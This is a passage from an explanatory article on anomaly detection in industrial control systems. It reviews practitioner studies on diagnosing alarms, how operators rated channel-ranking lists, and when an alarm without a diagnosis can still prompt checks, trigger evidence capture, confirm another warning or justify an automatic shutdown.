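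Process data may not show what caused an alarm. *Data Driven Anomaly Detection and Inference*, a University of Glasgow research group's description of its work, notes that different anomalies in a PLC can produce similar observations. It adds that the lack of commercial forensic tools for control systems makes it harder to work out how to restore a plant.

Operators then have to search through signals and logs by hand, which Woo and colleagues describe as slow and reliant on scarce expertise. Blakely's sodium loop had 143 channels. If checking a channel against an independent reading took five minutes and every channel was equally likely to be the manipulated one, the search would take six hours on average, but the tank in the earlier example could overflow in an hour and a half. An experienced operator would start with the likeliest components. A ranking of the channels might also help,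 although the best one in Fung and colleagues' tests put the manipulated channel first in only 39% of detected cases.

The search can also go wrong if operators rely on the control room's screens. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes attacks since at least March 2026 on controllers in US water, energy and government facilities, which US agencies attribute to a group they believe is affiliated with Iran. The FBI found that the attackers had manipulated the data on operators' displays. An operator who checked such a display after an alarm could conclude that nothing was wrong.

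An alarm's value also depends on who receives it. Professionals surveyed by Asiri and colleagues reported that security staff may mistake a malicious change to a pump's set point for a routine adjustment. Process engineers may notice an odd reading but miss the significance of unexpected outside connections from an operator's display. Even when both groups agree on the cause, someone needs the authority to act. The training organisation SANS reports that responses in real incidents and exercises often stall because nobody is sure who leads containment or who may isolate a control system.

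### What practitioners struggle with

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, asked why plants rarely use AI-based detectors, even though researchers report that the detectors work. They held semi-structured interviews with 18 practitioners who protect industrial systems. The practitioners often struggled with tasks beyond detecting anomalies, such as diagnosing alarms.

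The interviews also covered coordinating the response to an alarm and using past alarms to improve the rules. A poster on the project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), divides the work of staff into three stages: setting up the detection system before an incident, diagnosing and responding to alarms during it, and improving the alarm system afterwards. Most research in this field concerns the first stage. Fung and colleagues propose building AI tools for the other two as well.

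The barriers to adoption they identified include limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology, and the poster adds technical capability and regulatory requirements. A more accurate detector would not remove most of these barriers. A plant that doesn't record enough data can't train the detector, and operators who distrust a vendor have little reason to believe its accuracy figures. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes University of Bristol researchers who hope to encourage adoption by adding explanations to a detector.

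Eighteen interviews are enough to identify problems but not to measure how common they are. Few plants use AI-based detectors, so much of what the practitioners described probably came from experience with conventional alarms, many of which at least identify a sensor. Alarms that don't identify one are unlikely to be easier to diagnose.

In surveys by Asiri and colleagues, 18 of 20 industrial security professionals agreed that they often have to judge for themselves whether an automated alert is accurate, and 19 agreed that detection and preliminary analysis need a human in the loop. The researchers recruited participants through a UK-based organisation and their own networks, so these shares may not hold elsewhere.

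### A survey of seven people

Alongside their 2024 attribution experiments, Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people, mostly security specialists and engineers, to learn whether an imperfect ranking of channels would still be useful. Four described detection as a first step, followed by manual investigation and correction. Three complained of false positives that sent operators on "wild goose chases", and two complained that alerts lacked the data or context needed to trace a cause.

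The participants looked at a sample output for one SWaT attack, a list of channels ranked by attribution score. They rated its usefulness from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful) for different list lengths and error rates. The error rate, in brackets below, is the share of attacks for which the manipulated channel would be missing from the list.

| Channels listed | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
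|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 channels, which can't omit the manipulated one, scored 2.43. This list was the survey's closest equivalent to a system-wide alarm, though it still ranked the channels. The full list scored higher than every list with a high error rate, so a short list that is often wrong may be worse than no short list. The high error rates roughly match those from ranking by residual on SWaT with one of the recurrent networks, and the medium rates match those of the best combined method.

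Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would prefer lists of 10 to 20 channels. The ratings support this only because the longer lists had lower error rates. When two lists had the same error rate, participants usually rated the shorter one as high or higher. At a 10% error rate, for example, a list of five channels scored 4.14 and a list of twenty scored 3.14. The participants seem to have cared mostly about whether the list would contain the right channel.

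Even that reading is tentative, because only seven people took the survey. If one of them had changed one rating by a single point, the average would have moved by 0.14. The paper's summary describes the average rating of 2.86 for ten channels as "slightly" useful and 3.14 for twenty as "moderately" useful, a difference of two points across the whole group. Four of the seven had used machine-learning detectors, but even if the seven were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider profession would run from 18% to 90%. The sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited through emailed flyers and LinkedIn messages, and one respondent worked on ground control for unmanned vehicles. The respondents were also rating a hypothetical display, not using one while running a plant. The survey can help decide what to ask a larger group, but it can't establish how useful attribution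 is.

### Uses that don't depend on the cause

A system-wide alarm can be valuable when the same response makes sense whatever the cause. The simplest response is to check a few safety-critical quantities independently. If staff normally read the tank's level by hand every eight hours, an alarm can prompt them to read it immediately. At 20 minutes a check, three false alarms a day would take an hour of staff time. That is a significant burden, but many plants could manage it, and staff would know what to do after an alarm and how soon to do it.

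This works if staff can finish the check before the harm develops and are free to do it, which they may not be. Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing* describes a plant upset that produces 340 conventional alarms in five minutes, and operators stop telling them apart. Another alarm reporting that the plant is abnormal would add nothing. Such an alarm is more useful when the control room is quiet and the conventional alarms have missed something.

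Staff also have to believe the alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool identified the malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Operators get used to ignoring a detector when only one in a thousand of its alarms is real.

People can sometimes sort real alarms from false ones without a full diagnosis. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts judged six cases from their own security centre, which monitors computer networks. Their decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. This is some evidence that an unexplained alarm can still lead to a good decision, but four of the six cases had harmless causes, so an analyst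 who dismissed every alarm would have been right at least 67% of the time. Plant operators who correctly decide that an alarm is real would also still need to work out how to respond, such as which valve to close.

Using an alarm without diagnosis to preserve evidence is even easier to justify, because a false alarm then does little harm. In a separate survey by Asiri and colleagues, 31 of 32 respondents rated the data in controllers and other field devices as highly volatile, meaning that it soon disappears. An alarm could trigger automatic saving of network traffic, controller settings and recent process data, which engineers could use to rank the channels again after the event.

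The saved evidence will often be incomplete. Field devices may not log who connected to them or what firmware they were running. Respondents also reported that they couldn't install security tools on some vendors' equipment without permission. The alarm has to come while the data still exist, so this use suits attacks that a detector catches early. An attacker could trigger repeated alarms to fill the storage, but a plant can limit that by capping how much it saves each time.

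A system-wide alarm can also help confirm another warning. Suppose a network monitor raises one false alarm a week, independently of the process detector's three a day. False alarms from the two systems would fall within ten minutes of each other by chance about twice a year. If one attack a year sets off both systems within ten minutes, about one in three of these paired alarms is real, compared with about one in a thousand alarms from the process detector alone. If the network monitor raised one false alarm a day instead, about one pair in 16 would be real.

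The calculation fails if both systems react to the same harmless event. A technician who connects a laptop and adjusts a pump could set off both, so the plant would need to compare alarms with its maintenance schedule. The calculation also fails if an attacker avoids triggering the network monitor, so the absence of a second warning doesn't prove that the first was false.

### Automatic shutdown

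If stopping the process is safe whatever the cause, operators may not need a diagnosis before they act. A plant could even let the detector stop the process automatically. This makes sense on average if

pH > (1 − p)C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that a shutdown would prevent and C is the cost of an unnecessary one. With one real alarm among 1,052, H has to be more than 1,051 times C. If an unnecessary shutdown costs $20,000, for instance, the shutdown has to prevent at least $21 million of damage each time the alarm is real. The plant would also stop about three times a day, which few could tolerate at any price. With the paired alarms, where about one in three is real, H has to be only a little more than twice C.

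Many processes have no single state that is safe whatever caused the alarm. Stopping the inflow protects a tank that is about to overflow, but stopping the flow of coolant could damage the equipment it cools. Water and power customers may also need the plant to keep running. Asiri and colleagues warn that false positives from security tools that misread industrial protocols can lead to unnecessary emergency shutdowns. Security teams in ordinary companies have similar worries. Target's staff had switched off a function that could have automatically deleted the malware. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because frequent false alarms have reduced trust in the tools.

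An automatic response also gives an attacker a new way to stop production. The attacker only has to make the plant look abnormal, and does not need to damage anything or avoid detection. The number of false alarms then depends on the attacker as well as on noise, so a value of p calculated from past records no longer applies.

A plant can reduce this risk by requiring confirmation from a separately wired sensor before it shuts anything down, or by limiting the automatic response to steps that operators can quickly reverse. For the tank, a float switch that closes the inlet valve at a dangerous level, without relying on the controller or the anomaly detector, would stop an overflow whether the cause was a fault or an attack.
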